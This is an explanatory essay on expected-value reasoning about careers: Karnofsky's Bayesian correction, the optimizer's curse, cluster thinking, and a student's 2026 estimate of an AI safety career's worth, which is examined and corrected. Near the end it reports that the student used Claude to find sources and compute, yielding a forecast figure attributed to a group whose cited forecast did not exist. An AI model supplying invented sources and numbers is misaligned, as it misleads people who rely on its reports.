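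Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, commented that Karnofsky was criticising the use of unadjusted figures, and that a correctly calculated expected value would already take the prior into account. Karnofsky agreed that he wasn't arguing against maximising expected value. Amodei thought the objection went further than a technical point about adjustment. Like 80,000 Hours, he accepted expected value as a standard but doubted explicit calculations as a method, because they are too hard to do well and rules of thumb tend to be more reliable.

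### Why the winner tends to disappoint

Choosing the highest of several estimates makes the problem worse, because it favours overestimates. The chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, an effect Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose someone is comparing three careers that would each really save 10 lives. Her estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 or 15, so it is right on average. The highest of the three estimates will be 15 unless all of them are 5, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate is therefore 13.75 on average, which is 3.75 too high. If she compared ten careers instead, the highest estimate would be 15 almost every time. Comparing more careers makes her top estimate less trustworthy, although it may turn up a better option when the careers really differ.

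Smith and Winkler's example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, uses three options that are all worth exactly zero. When the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks if the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation and found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

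An option can turn out worse than its estimate and still be the best choice. If every estimate is equally rough and we have the same prior for every option, the correction shrinks all the estimates in the same proportion and their order stays the same. The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others. With Karnofsky's prior, an estimate of 5 with an error of 1 becomes 2.5, and an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 becomes 1, so the option that looked better now looks worse. The correction therefore matters much less for somebody choosing between two jobs in the same speculative field than for the nurse deciding between her vaccination programme and a job aimed at preventing extinction.

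### Where the prior comes from

Smith and Winkler's remedy was the same in principle as Karnofsky's. They would assign a prior to the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, and rank the options by the corrected figures. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, they did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did an overlapping paper published a year later. This kind of analysis can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If fifty comparable projects have estimates with a variance of 5, and we know that errors account for 4 of that, the true values have a variance of about 1.

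Careers that aim to prevent extinction don't supply such data. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former analyst who had led GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness work, argues that the remedy is unworkable in most cases where effective altruists need it. Few philanthropic programmes have rigorously measured results, and many causes are new. The analyst tried to estimate the chance that someone will build a computer emulation of a whole human brain during the analyst's lifetime. The first answer was 1 in 10,000, the second was 1 in 100, and a compromise between them was 1 in 1,000.

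Karnofsky admitted much of this in 2011. A prior requires a reference class, and it isn't clear whether a deworming charity belongs with other deworming charities, health charities or everything people do to help others. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's post, calculated how much the result depends on such choices. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this figure was for a charity in the top 5%. The prior expectation for a charity of this kind is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry thought this explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

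Karnofsky's solution was to leave his prior unwritten, because he thought his brain drew on far more experience than he could list and that formalising the prior could make it less accurate. The former GiveWell analyst found this odd, since anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation. On this view, Karnofsky was recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. The criticism of the name seems fair, because an unwritten correction can't be checked, and anyone who dislikes a calculation's result can always claim to have a sceptical prior.

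But leaving out the prior is also an assumption. In the formula, the corrected value equals the raw estimate only when s is infinite, which means that every level of impact is equally plausible in advance, and nobody believes that about careers. A person without a precise prior can still work out how wide it would have to be to change her decision. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10, for example, has a corrected value above 1 only if s is more than about 3.3. She then has to judge whether options vary that much, which is hard, but easier than specifying the whole prior.

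### The reply on LessWrong

A long reply to Karnofsky, posted on LessWrong in March 2013, defended competent efforts to reduce existential risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for it, although Karnofsky gave feedback before it was published.

The reply began by restating his point without bell curves. Suppose a charity wants to invent "metawidgets". There is a 49.99% chance that they are impossible and worth 0, a 50% chance they are mildly useful and worth 1, and a 0.01% chance they are worth 100. The expected value is 0.51. An analyst then studies them with a method that finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. She reports a value of 100. She is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. Yet the expected value rises only to about 0.54, because 100 was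 so improbable to begin with.

The same report would matter a great deal with a different prior. If the chance that metawidgets are worth 100 had started at 1%, with the chance that they are worth nothing lowered to match, the report would raise the expected value to about 4.4. According to the reply, Karnofsky's conclusion about extinction depends on starting probabilities far more extreme than the 0.01% in this example, and nobody has good grounds for them.

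The reply also warned that, whatever the prior, an estimate may already include its author's scepticism. Suppose a researcher's raw evidence points to 10 with an error of 1, and she shares Karnofsky's prior. She corrects the figure and publishes 5. If a reader with the same prior and the same information mistakes this for raw evidence with an error of 1, he will cut it again to 2.5. He should adjust her figure only to the extent that his prior differs from hers. Before discounting somebody's estimate of the chance that a career succeeds, it helps to know how much they have already discounted it. The reply didn't treat this problem as decisive, and accepted that an intuitive correction might still be better than none.

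### How a bell curve rules out success

The more serious objection is that a bell-curve prior treats very large values as almost impossible. A value ten standard deviations above the mean is only e⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²², times as plausible as the mean. Someone who gave a claim odds that low would still doubt it after seeing sixty heads in a row from a coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is fair otherwise. Very few people are that sure that no career can do enormous good.

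Yudkowsky noticed something similar when Karnofsky posted *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* on LessWrong in 2011. In the example where an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5, neither the prior's curve nor the estimate's curve gives 5 much support. If both curves were right, an estimate as high as 10 would turn up about once in a trillion tries. Yudkowsky thought it was more sensible to suspect that one of the curves was wrong than to average them. This objection is weaker when the error is 10, because high estimates are then common and an average option could easily have produced one. Another reader pointed out that the numbers were only meant to show how the adjustment works.

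The cost-effectiveness of real charities fits a bell curve badly. Carl Shulman, whose comments the reply drew on, observed that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A bell curve gives a charity about one chance in 30,000 of being more than four standard deviations above average, and about one in 800 billion of being more than seven above. Anyone who took such a prior seriously would have to conclude that reports of smallpox's eradication were fabricated or mistaken.

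Shulman also argued that a bell-curve prior has an absurd consequence. The prior makes it nearly certain that no charity is immensely valuable. But if humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, some ways of preventing catastrophes must be immensely valuable. The prior therefore implies that humanity almost certainly faces an early end or a limited future, and we can't infer that from beliefs about charities.

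Karnofsky had said that his analysis could be extended to log-normal quantities by using their logarithms. The formula does work on logarithms, but it then gives a corrected median, and the expected value is higher. Suppose the newcomer's median estimate of 10,000 lives saved is uncertain by a factor of 100. Suppose also that, before making it, she thought careers like hers save a median of 10 lives, give or take a factor of 10. In powers of ten, the prior is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The weighted average is (1 + 4/4)/(1 + 1/4), or 1.6, so the corrected median is about 40 lives. The corrected mean is about eight times as high.

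| Prior for careers like hers | Corrected median | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 10,000 lives | about 400 million lives |
| 10 lives, give or take a factor of 10 | 40 lives | about 330 lives |
| 10 lives, give or take a factor of 5 | 21 lives | about 67 lives |

These figures support both sides. Without a prior, the long upper tail produces an expected value in the hundreds of millions, and even a loose prior removes nearly all of it, which is a strong reason to make some correction. But a larger estimate with the same relative uncertainty would now raise the corrected value instead of lowering it. And whether the newcomer's career beats the nurse's vaccination job, worth 82 lives, depends on whether the prior assumes that such careers typically vary by a factor of 5 or 10. The newcomer probably doesn't know which is right.

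### All or nothing

The reply proposed a simpler model to avoid arguing about curves. In this model, an estimate E is either right, with probability p, or worthless. The option is then worth p × E, so the comparison again depends on a threshold, this time for p.

The main example was asteroids. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. If such an impact would kill everyone, ruling one out for a century saves, in expectation, about 10,000 people now alive (rounding the population up to ten billion) and a millionth of the value of the future. According to the reply, the programme that ruled out an imminent impact cost roughly $100 million. Each $10,000 therefore saved one life and one ten-billionth of the value of the future, while the same money spent on international aid would have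 saved about ten lives. The asteroid programme does as much good per dollar as aid if humanity's whole future is worth about ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

If someone values the future at a million times the lives of everyone now alive, the same $10,000 is worth about a million lives, and it beats aid as long as p is above 1 in 100,000. The reply's next example was AI. Anna Salamon had estimated in a talk that research on AI risk saved about eight living people per dollar in expectation. Even if future generations counted for nothing, aid at $1,000 per life would do better only if this estimate had less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

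The asteroid example does show that work against extinction can be extremely cost-effective, because its main inputs are a measured frequency and a known budget. It therefore counts against any prior that makes such returns nearly impossible. Salamon's figure has no comparable basis. Treating it as either right or worthless also ignores the likely case that it is a thousand times too high, and the case that the research does harm. The value of p still needs a justification too. One in 8,000 sounds very low, but Karnofsky had already warned that assuming a 99.99% chance of error can still be too optimistic.

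The disagreement is about how quickly large impacts become improbable. Karnofsky thought that for any reasonable prior, the probability of doing at least X units of good falls faster than X rises. The reply tested a prior of this kind, in which one option in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, roughly the figure claimed for good international aid, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Options in the second class are a thousand times rarer but save a hundred times as many lives for the same money, so the evidence for them has to make up only a factor of ten for them to compete. Strong evidence can overcome much longer odds. If you meet someone you know in a foreign city, the odds against it being that person may have been billions to one, but you still recognise them within seconds.

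But people practise recognising faces every day and can check whether they were right, while nobody has had much practice at recognising careers that avert extinction. The reply does show that a sceptical prior cannot settle the matter by itself. To show that existential-risk work is the better choice, its supporters need evidence about particular projects rather than a larger estimate of the stakes.

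In his 2011 comments, Yudkowsky also rejected arguments from small probabilities of large impacts. He wrote that he had repeatedly told his colleagues to stop making them, and that anybody who couldn't argue for a medium probability shouldn't bother. He thought AI passed this test because it was very likely to have an enormous effect on the world. But the probability that AI will have such an effect is separate from the probability that one more donation or career will change it.

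### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky restated his case with less mathematics in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means building one model of the world, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, noting which choice each supports, and limiting the influence of uncertain perspectives, however large the numbers they produce.

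He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity to colonise space. A sequence thinker might cut her estimate for the space charity by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer vaccination and by 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record, which leaves 1/8,000 of the original. If she also halves the vaccination estimate twice, she still favours the space charity whenever its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. A cluster thinker with the same facts counts the huge, shaky estimate as one point for the space charity and weighs it against several firmer points for vaccination.

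Part of the case for cluster thinking is that a single bad input can ruin a long calculation. Robin Hanson had argued for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, by giving probabilities of 50 to 80% to each of ten conditions. If the true figure for one of them is 1 in 100,000, or if he overlooked a very unlikely eleventh condition, the result is useless. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk person who has an argument for jumping from a height. A firm limit on how much any strange argument can count would protect him better than adjusting the figures, because his impaired judgement would also choose the adjustments.

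Robert Wiblin, commenting on GiveWell's post, objected to such a limit with an example. Suppose the space charity already has the top score for potential impact but loses overall, and astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The charity's score can't rise any further, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them where the most is at stake, which could lower their expected value. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought that even an ideal reasoner might not react to the discovery. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked for GiveWell, had a similar worry about dangers. Suppose the arguments for an action are that refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy, and the argument against it is that it could conceivably cause a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead thought the one uncertain argument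 should be able to outweigh the other three.

### Measurements or rival theories

Karnofsky (2014) also tried to express cluster thinking as a formula, in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. The formula takes each perspective's estimate of an action's expected value and averages these estimates using the inverse-variance weights from 2011. Beckstead tested it on two models, one that puts the value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives about 1,089, although under the second model the value is almost certainly far higher. If the models are rival theories that are equally likely to be right, the expected value is 5,500.

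The two answers rest on different ideas of what a model is. Inverse-variance weighting suits several noisy measurements of one quantity, such as readings from two thermometers. Weighting by probability suits theories of which only one can be true. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, observed that neither description quite fits, since no model is entirely accurate and models usually share some of their errors. But the choice has large consequences for existential risk. Under inverse-variance weighting, a rough model with enormous stakes hardly affects the result. If we instead treat the same model as a theory with a 1% chance of being true, it contributes 1% of its stakes, which may outweigh everything else. Much of the uncertainty about extinction does seem to be about which theory is true, such as whether future generations matter as much as we do, rather than about noisy measurements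 of one quantity.

Karnofsky later added a note that the formal version uses medians, because very long-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. He thought the same qualitative points applied to means but hadn't constructed a realistic example. The choice between median and mean can matter a lot, as with the newcomer's 40 and 330 lives.

### How Karnofsky's view of catastrophic risk changed

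Karnofsky denied in 2014 that his correction ruled out charities working against extinction. He wrote that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and that he supported precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, even without precise estimates. He also thought a donor who knew the people and the issues well could be justified in supporting a project with a very small estimated chance of success. But he rejected the idea that a charity has an expected value of 10⁴⁴ lives because someone is "not confident enough to go below one in a million" when estimating a probability. At MIRI's request, he added that the institute believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

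But his view of the arguments had changed. In the post on sequence thinking, he listed several ideas that he had first resisted and now thought extremely important. One was the view among effective altruists concerned with the long-term future about which catastrophic risks are most worrying. It had looked to him like a naive chain of logic, but he had come to believe that it was more thoroughly researched than he had realised and that the main inputs were less uncertain. By his own formula, lower uncertainty is a good reason to change one's mind. If an estimate stays at 10 but its error falls from 10 to 3, its corrected value rises from 0.1 to 1.

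He also concluded that the world needed more sequence thinking, because it generates unusual ideas and makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. He wanted to explore ideas with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking. An organisation that influences a lot of money could follow this advice by backing several causes that rest on conflicting assumptions. A person with one career has less room to do this, but she can test an unusual idea for a few months before deciding whether to commit to it.

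By mid-2014 GiveWell was seriously considering catastrophic risks alongside global health and the suffering of farm animals. Part of this work belonged to GiveWell Labs, a joint project with the foundation Good Ventures, which became the Open Philanthropy Project that August, according to a note in GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*. By 2019 Karnofsky was chief executive of the Open Philanthropy Project, and his former colleague at Coverage Critic described its strategy as high-risk and high-reward. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior research analysts, had previously run MIRI and had written an article recommending Bayesian adjustment as the solution to the optimizer's curse.

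## A student's calculation of the value of an AI safety career

In April 2026, Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, did the kind of calculation that Baez had declined to do. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hassan, 2026) compared research on preventing AI catastrophes with starting a company and giving away the profits. It estimated that the research was as valuable as donating $5.1 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends, an amount almost nobody can afford. Hassan had tried to keep every assumption modest. In May, a reader pointed out that one of the main inputs was about 33 times lower than the forecast it was supposedly based on.

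### Reasoning from a lower bound

Hassan took the idea from *Doing Good Better* (2015), a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who calls it lower-bound reasoning. You deliberately choose low values for all the inputs and multiply them. If the product still beats the alternative, you don't need the true values, because they could only widen the gap.

MacAskill's example was a student of philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) at Oxford who wondered whether to go into politics. Amia Srinivasan reports his figures in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of the book. Historically, about one in thirty politically ambitious PPE students had become a member of Parliament. Using conservative estimates of the resources an average member controls, MacAskill put the expected value of running for Parliament at £8 million, more than that of the student's other options.

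A longer version of this sum appears in 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*. It starts with the £720 billion that the British government spent in 2013, and estimates that members of Parliament and ministers influence a sixteenth of it, and that one capable and motivated PPE graduate can expect 1/300 of that influence, or £150 million. Influence over a budget is harder to direct than one's own money, so 80,000 Hours divides this by a number between 2 and 20 and gets £7.5 million to £75 million. It thought the error was at least tenfold, and tried to compensate by choosing conservative inputs. Some inputs could be counted, such as the number of PPE graduates in Parliament and the cabinet, but others were guesses, such as giving voters half of all influence over policy.

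Srinivasan objected that the more uncertain the figures are, the less useful the calculation is and the more we rely on common sense, which could already have told the student that politics might be worthwhile. Lower-bound reasoning partly answers this objection, because the figures don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't too high. But every input has to meet that condition, since one that is far too high can undo the caution in all the others. The value of the alternative also has to be an upper bound, or the comparison isn't cautious.

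The method also gives better grounds for accepting a career than for rejecting one. Suppose six inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3. Dividing each by 3 lowers the product 729-fold, although the combined uncertainty is only a factor of about 15 if the errors are independent and log-normal. A career that still beats the alternatives after such a cut therefore has a strong case, but one that doesn't may still be the better choice.

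### Where the inputs came from

Hassan's main result depends on seven inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A forecasting group's supposed view |
| Reduction in risk per doubling of research | 5% | A forum commenter's suggestion |
| The student's own research | 1.7 researcher-years | Publication counts and a forecast of when AI will overtake researchers |
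| The whole field's research | 15,000 researcher-years | A headcount, probably projected forward |
| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | Judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth data and an assumed risk of extinction |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's estimates |

The cost of saving a life is the best-supported figure in the calculation. GiveWell estimates it at roughly $3,000 to $5,500, based on programmes whose effects researchers have measured.

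Hassan estimates that the student would do about 1.7 average years' worth of research, a figure based on one measurement and two guesses. A 1989 study of Norwegian universities found that the more productive half of tenured academics produced almost 85% of the research, so the other half averaged about 0.3 times the overall mean. Hassan credits a new researcher with 0.3 of an average year's work in each of the first two years and 0.7 in each of the next two. The career would start in May 2029 and end around the beginning of 2033, when Hassan expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. After that, either AI does the research or it is too late. The total for those 3.6 years is 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7. Nobody knows whether Norwegian professors are a good guide to young AI researchers, and the AGI date matters even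 more. If AGI arrived two years earlier, the total would fall to about 0.5, and if it arrived before graduation, the student would contribute nothing.

The field's 15,000 researcher-years are probably a projection too. Hassan cites a count of about 1,100 people, with the technical side growing by 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would do about 14,700 researcher-years of work in seven years.

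To estimate how many people are at stake, Hassan starts with the present rate of 3.3 billion births per 25-year generation and assumes a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The expected number of future births is then about 3.3 billion divided by 0.02, or 165 billion. Hassan counts half of these, because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent. Adding the eight billion people now alive gives about 90 billion. The 2% is deliberately pessimistic. Hassan cites experts who put the risk from everything except AI at roughly 3% per century, or about 0.75% per generation, which would raise the total to around 230 billion.

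The 30% is an estimate of how much of the student's work nobody else would have done. Hassan calls it a judgement call and offers one piece of evidence. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Hassan takes this as a sign that good researchers are not fully replaceable. It could also mean the opposite, because more applicants make it more likely that somebody else would have taken the job. The answer depends on whether the field is short of able people or jobs.

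Hassan was least confident about the 5%, and wrote that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. The calculation assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of the remaining risk, so one doubling would lower a 0.75% risk to about 0.71%, and a second would lower it to about 0.68%. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 would therefore reduce the risk by the same proportion as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so an extra year of work does a tenth as much in a field that is ten times as large.

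### Rebuilding the product

These inputs are enough to redo the sum:

- adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000), or about 0.000163 of a doubling;
- at 5% per doubling, this removes about 0.0008% of the risk;
- removing 0.0008% of a 0.75% risk averts a catastrophe with a probability of about 6 in 100 million;
- keeping the 30% that nobody else would have done leaves about 1.8 in 100 million, or 1 in 54 million;
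- multiplying by 90 billion people gives about 1,650 lives, which would cost $6.6 million to save at $4,000 each.

Hassan's published total is $13.6 million, about twice as much. Converting that total into annual donations is a separate step and doesn't explain the gap. Hassan argues that AGI makes donations to global health less valuable. If AGI goes well, it would soon have saved the same children anyway, so Hassan counts only 10% of the donation's value, which is another guess. If AGI goes badly, the children die in the catastrophe. Weighting these cases by their probabilities leaves a donation with about 74% of its original value. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 gives $18.4 million, and spreading that over 3.6 years gives the $5.1 million a year.

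The published total fits a different calculation, in which the whole field reduces the risk by 15% and every researcher-year gets an equal share of the credit. Three doublings at 5% each would achieve roughly that reduction. On these assumptions, the student's share is about 3,440 lives, or $13.8 million.

Another of Hassan's figures supports the same conclusion. Hassan writes that lowering the reduction per doubling to a "very-skeptical" 3% brings the result down to $1 million a year. If nothing else changed, the result should fall in proportion, from $5.1 million to about $3.1 million. But if 3% is the reduction achieved by the entire field, and it replaces 15%, the result falls fivefold, to $1 million. Hassan also lists reasons for rejecting AI safety work, and describes a reduction of less than 3% there as meaning that "the entire field is nearly useless", which supports this reading.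 The calculator seems to have treated a percentage for the whole field as a percentage per doubling, or at least the post describes it that way.

### Average and marginal impact

The rule about doublings came from a criticism of an earlier estimate, the only one Hassan had found. In 2022 Jordan Taylor published a table of what an AI safety career is worth under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. Taylor concluded that the work looks tremendously valuable unless you are confident in a fairly specific combination of beliefs, such as that the field will have plenty of staff, that it will very probably fail, and that humanity will soon die out anyway.

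Taylor divided the chance that the whole field averts a disaster by the number of people in the field. That gives the average impact per person, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person would add. A commenter objected that 500 people would probably have far more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. To use invented figures, if 500 people have an 8% chance and 1,000 have a 10% chance, the average is 1 in 10,000 per person, but the second 500 people add an average of only 1 in 25,000 each. The commenter proposed a reduction of 5 to 10% per doubling instead, and expected the results to be only a little smaller. Taylor added a correction to the spreadsheet.

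Hassan adopted the commenter's rule, but the published total looks like the kind of average the commenter had criticised. If the field has done N researcher-years of work and doubled n times along the way, removing a share r of the risk each time, the total reduction is about nr, and the average per researcher-year is nr/N. The marginal reduction is r/(N ln 2), so the average is larger by a factor of n × ln 2, or about 0.69n. After three doublings this factor is 2.1, which accounts for the gap between $13.8 million and $6.6 million. After ten doublings it would be 6.9.

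Returns may not diminish. If a project needs fifty people before it works at all, the fiftieth may add much more than the tenth. But someone who assumes diminishing returns when choosing the inputs should still assume them when multiplying those inputs.

An average can also mislead because a few people may do most of the good. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an earlier forum post, measures impact in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. In one of its models, a tenth of the people in the field account for nine tenths of the impact. People in the field then avert 286 microdooms on average, but the median person averts 31. Even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, which is below the average. A student who doesn't know where she will rank should still use the average to calculate expected value, since she might be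 one of the few who do most of the good. Once she has evidence about her own ability, she should use that instead.

### How low the estimate can go

The same post claims that all its models put the value of an extra career at one microdoom or more. Its model with diminishing returns gives 49, and its linear model gives 10. The rebuilt version of Hassan's estimate gives about 0.018, less than a fiftieth of the claimed minimum. The results differ mainly because the microdoom models assume a risk above 20%, a small field and a large effect of research on the risk.

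Hassan's inputs are therefore sceptical by the standards of people who make these estimates, but not the most sceptical available. The 0.75% is twice the 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction that Hassan quotes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The 5% per doubling is the bottom of one commenter's range, and nobody has shown that the true figure can't be lower. The table gives the result under several sets of assumptions. Every row keeps the 30% share, the $4,000 per life and the discount on donations, and every row except the first uses marginal impact.

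| Assumptions | Lives | Equivalent donations per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan's published result | 3,400 | $5.1 million |
| Same inputs, marginal impact | 1,650 | $2.5 million |
| Risk of 0.38% and 3% per doubling | 500 | $760,000 |
| The same, counting only people now alive | 45 | $67,000 |

In the first three rows, nearly everyone would do more good through research than by donating. In the fourth, a successful lawyer or engineer could do more good by donating. The third and fourth rows differ only in who counts, and that change affects the result more than halving the risk and lowering the effect of research combined.

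*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another post from April 2026, calculates a harsher lower bound. It counts only people now alive, assumes a 1% chance that twenty years of research lowers the final risk by 1%, and divides the benefit among 10,000 researchers. On these assumptions, a year of work saves about one life, slightly less than the 1.2 lives that Effective Altruism UK says a donation of £3,000 a year would save. The post's central estimate is one life for every five minutes of work. One person produced both figures in a couple of hours, and they differ by a factor of about 25,000. The lower bound is an average across researchers, so the value of one additional researcher would probably be lower still.

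Hassan listed the beliefs that would count against AI safety work, including a risk below 0.38%, a very small effect of research and a high chance that somebody else would have done the work. Hassan thought some of these were defensible, but that holding several at once would be overconfident. That is a reasonable warning to anyone who wants to be certain that the work is worthless, but moderate doubts also lower the expected value, because their effects multiply. If the risk, the effect of research and the share of the work that nobody else would have done are each a third of what Hassan assumed, the product falls 27-fold, from $2.5 million a year to about $90,000.

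### A forecast that was 33 times too low

The post says that 0.75% is roughly where Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, "would land" given its forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In May 2026, a member of the group commented that its published estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Even the most optimistic forecaster in the group had given a figure above 0.75%. The AGI forecast that Hassan attributed to Samotsvety in January 2026 didn't exist. The group's actual forecast dated from January 2023, and the commenter considered it outdated.

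Hassan couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from, having used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to find sources and do much of the calculating, and had probably not checked the number. Hassan added a correction but left the rest of the post unchanged, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. In the correction, Hassan endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply. But the Samotsvety member found the remaining inputs about right, and had independently reached an estimate in the same range as the corrected spreadsheet.

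This large error did not change the ranking of the two careers because it understated the risk, and research already beat donating at a risk of 0.75%. Lower-bound reasoning is meant to tolerate such underestimates. At a risk of 25%, the rebuilt estimate rises from 1,650 lives to about 55,000, and the equivalent donations rise from $2.5 million a year to about $83 million. A student who couldn't give the smaller sum couldn't give the larger one either.

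An error by the same factor in the other direction would have mattered. If the true risk were 33 times lower than 0.75%, the published $5.1 million a year would fall to about $150,000 and the rebuilt figure to about $75,000, and some bankers and founders give that much. That error would have been less than one percentage point, compared with about 24 for Hassan's actual mistake. Hassan had been trying to choose low values, which made an underestimate more likely, but an unchecked number could still have been too high.

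### Donations to what?

The ranking also depends on what Hassan compared the research with. Hassan wrote that at least 99% of American adults couldn't give even $2.5 million a year, but that is the wrong test for someone considering founding a company, because the few founders who give away fortunes can make the expected donation much larger than the typical one. A founder with a 2% chance of being able to give $1 billion before AGI arrives has an expected donation of $20 million, which is more than the $18.4 million that Hassan's published figures require. A 2% chance within four years is very optimistic, but Hassan's conclusion depends on the true chance being lower, and the post doesn't estimate it.

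Several commenters noticed that a founder who accepted the result wouldn't give the money to global health, and could fund AI safety research instead. If $200,000 a year paid for another researcher who was as good as Hassan and would otherwise have done something else, donating that much would do as much good as Hassan's own work. (The salary is invented, but one commenter thought much less than $1 million a year would be enough.) The comparison with GiveWell's charities shows that AI safety work can compete with global health on Hassan's assumptions, but not that Hassan should do the research personally instead of paying for it.

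Hassan chose this comparison because the post was meant to persuade people who cared about global poverty and doubted that AI was dangerous. Comparing two ways of reducing AI risk would have seemed circular to them.

### When a fivefold difference is enough

Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought it would be more useful to compare AI safety with other work on the long-term future. Hassan agreed, and suggested using the same model for pandemics and nuclear war by changing the level of risk, the effect of research and the person's own contribution. People using a common model would have to be consistent, so anyone who cites a high risk of pandemics to promote a biosecurity career would have to use the same figure when estimating how long humanity would survive after avoiding an AI catastrophe.

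Hassan would recommend acting on such a comparison only if one career came out at least five times better, and described this threshold as a hunch. To see what it implies, suppose two careers look equally good before we estimate their value, and the errors in the estimates are independent and log-normal. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, a career with a fivefold lead has about an 85% chance of really being better. If each is uncertain by a factor of 10, the chance is about 69%.

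The margin is more reasonable for comparing two careers in existential risk than for comparing one with donating, because errors in the number of people at stake and in the student's productivity mostly cancel. The remaining errors are in the level of risk, the effect of research and the chance of being replaced.

Those can still be large enough to outweigh a factor of five. Suppose Hassan had correctly estimated the value of a career in biosecurity at $70 million (an invented figure) and compared it with the published $13.6 million for AI safety. Biosecurity would have led by slightly more than five to one, so Hassan would have chosen it under the rule. Correcting the chance of an AI catastrophe to 25% would then have raised the AI figure to about $450 million and reversed the ranking. The mistake would therefore have led Hassan to the wrong career, even though it was harmless when the alternative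 was donating.

If two careers had equally rough estimates and were otherwise alike, even a small lead would be enough to decide between them, but careers are rarely that alike. The student may enjoy one job more, she may be better at it, or she may have a few months to improve the estimates. Five seems a sensible threshold for overriding those considerations, but Hassan calls it a "hunch", and the evidence for it is no stronger than that.

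### Work that makes things worse

Every input in Hassan's calculation is positive, so the lowest value even a sceptic can get is zero, which means the work achieves nothing. Dickens thought the model's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. He believed that much past research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. He also worried, with less confidence, that research on making current systems behave well takes people away from the harder problem of controlling far more capable ones.

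Yudkowsky, who had advised Baez to work on AI risk, made a similar objection. He agreed that the effect of working on AI would outweigh that of anything else a person did, but said it was difficult to make that effect positive. He thought even avoiding a negative effect was hard, because worthless research distracts other people, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

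*When is AI safety research harmful* describes another way useful research could backfire. Companies that build AI are likely to accept more risk than is good for society, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of disaster is below 10% (the figures are invented). Without safety research the chance is 20%, so the company holds the system back. Research lowers the chance to 9%, so the company releases the system. The researchers have more than halved the danger of the system, but they have also raised the chance of disaster from zero to 9%, at least for as long as the company would otherwise have waited.

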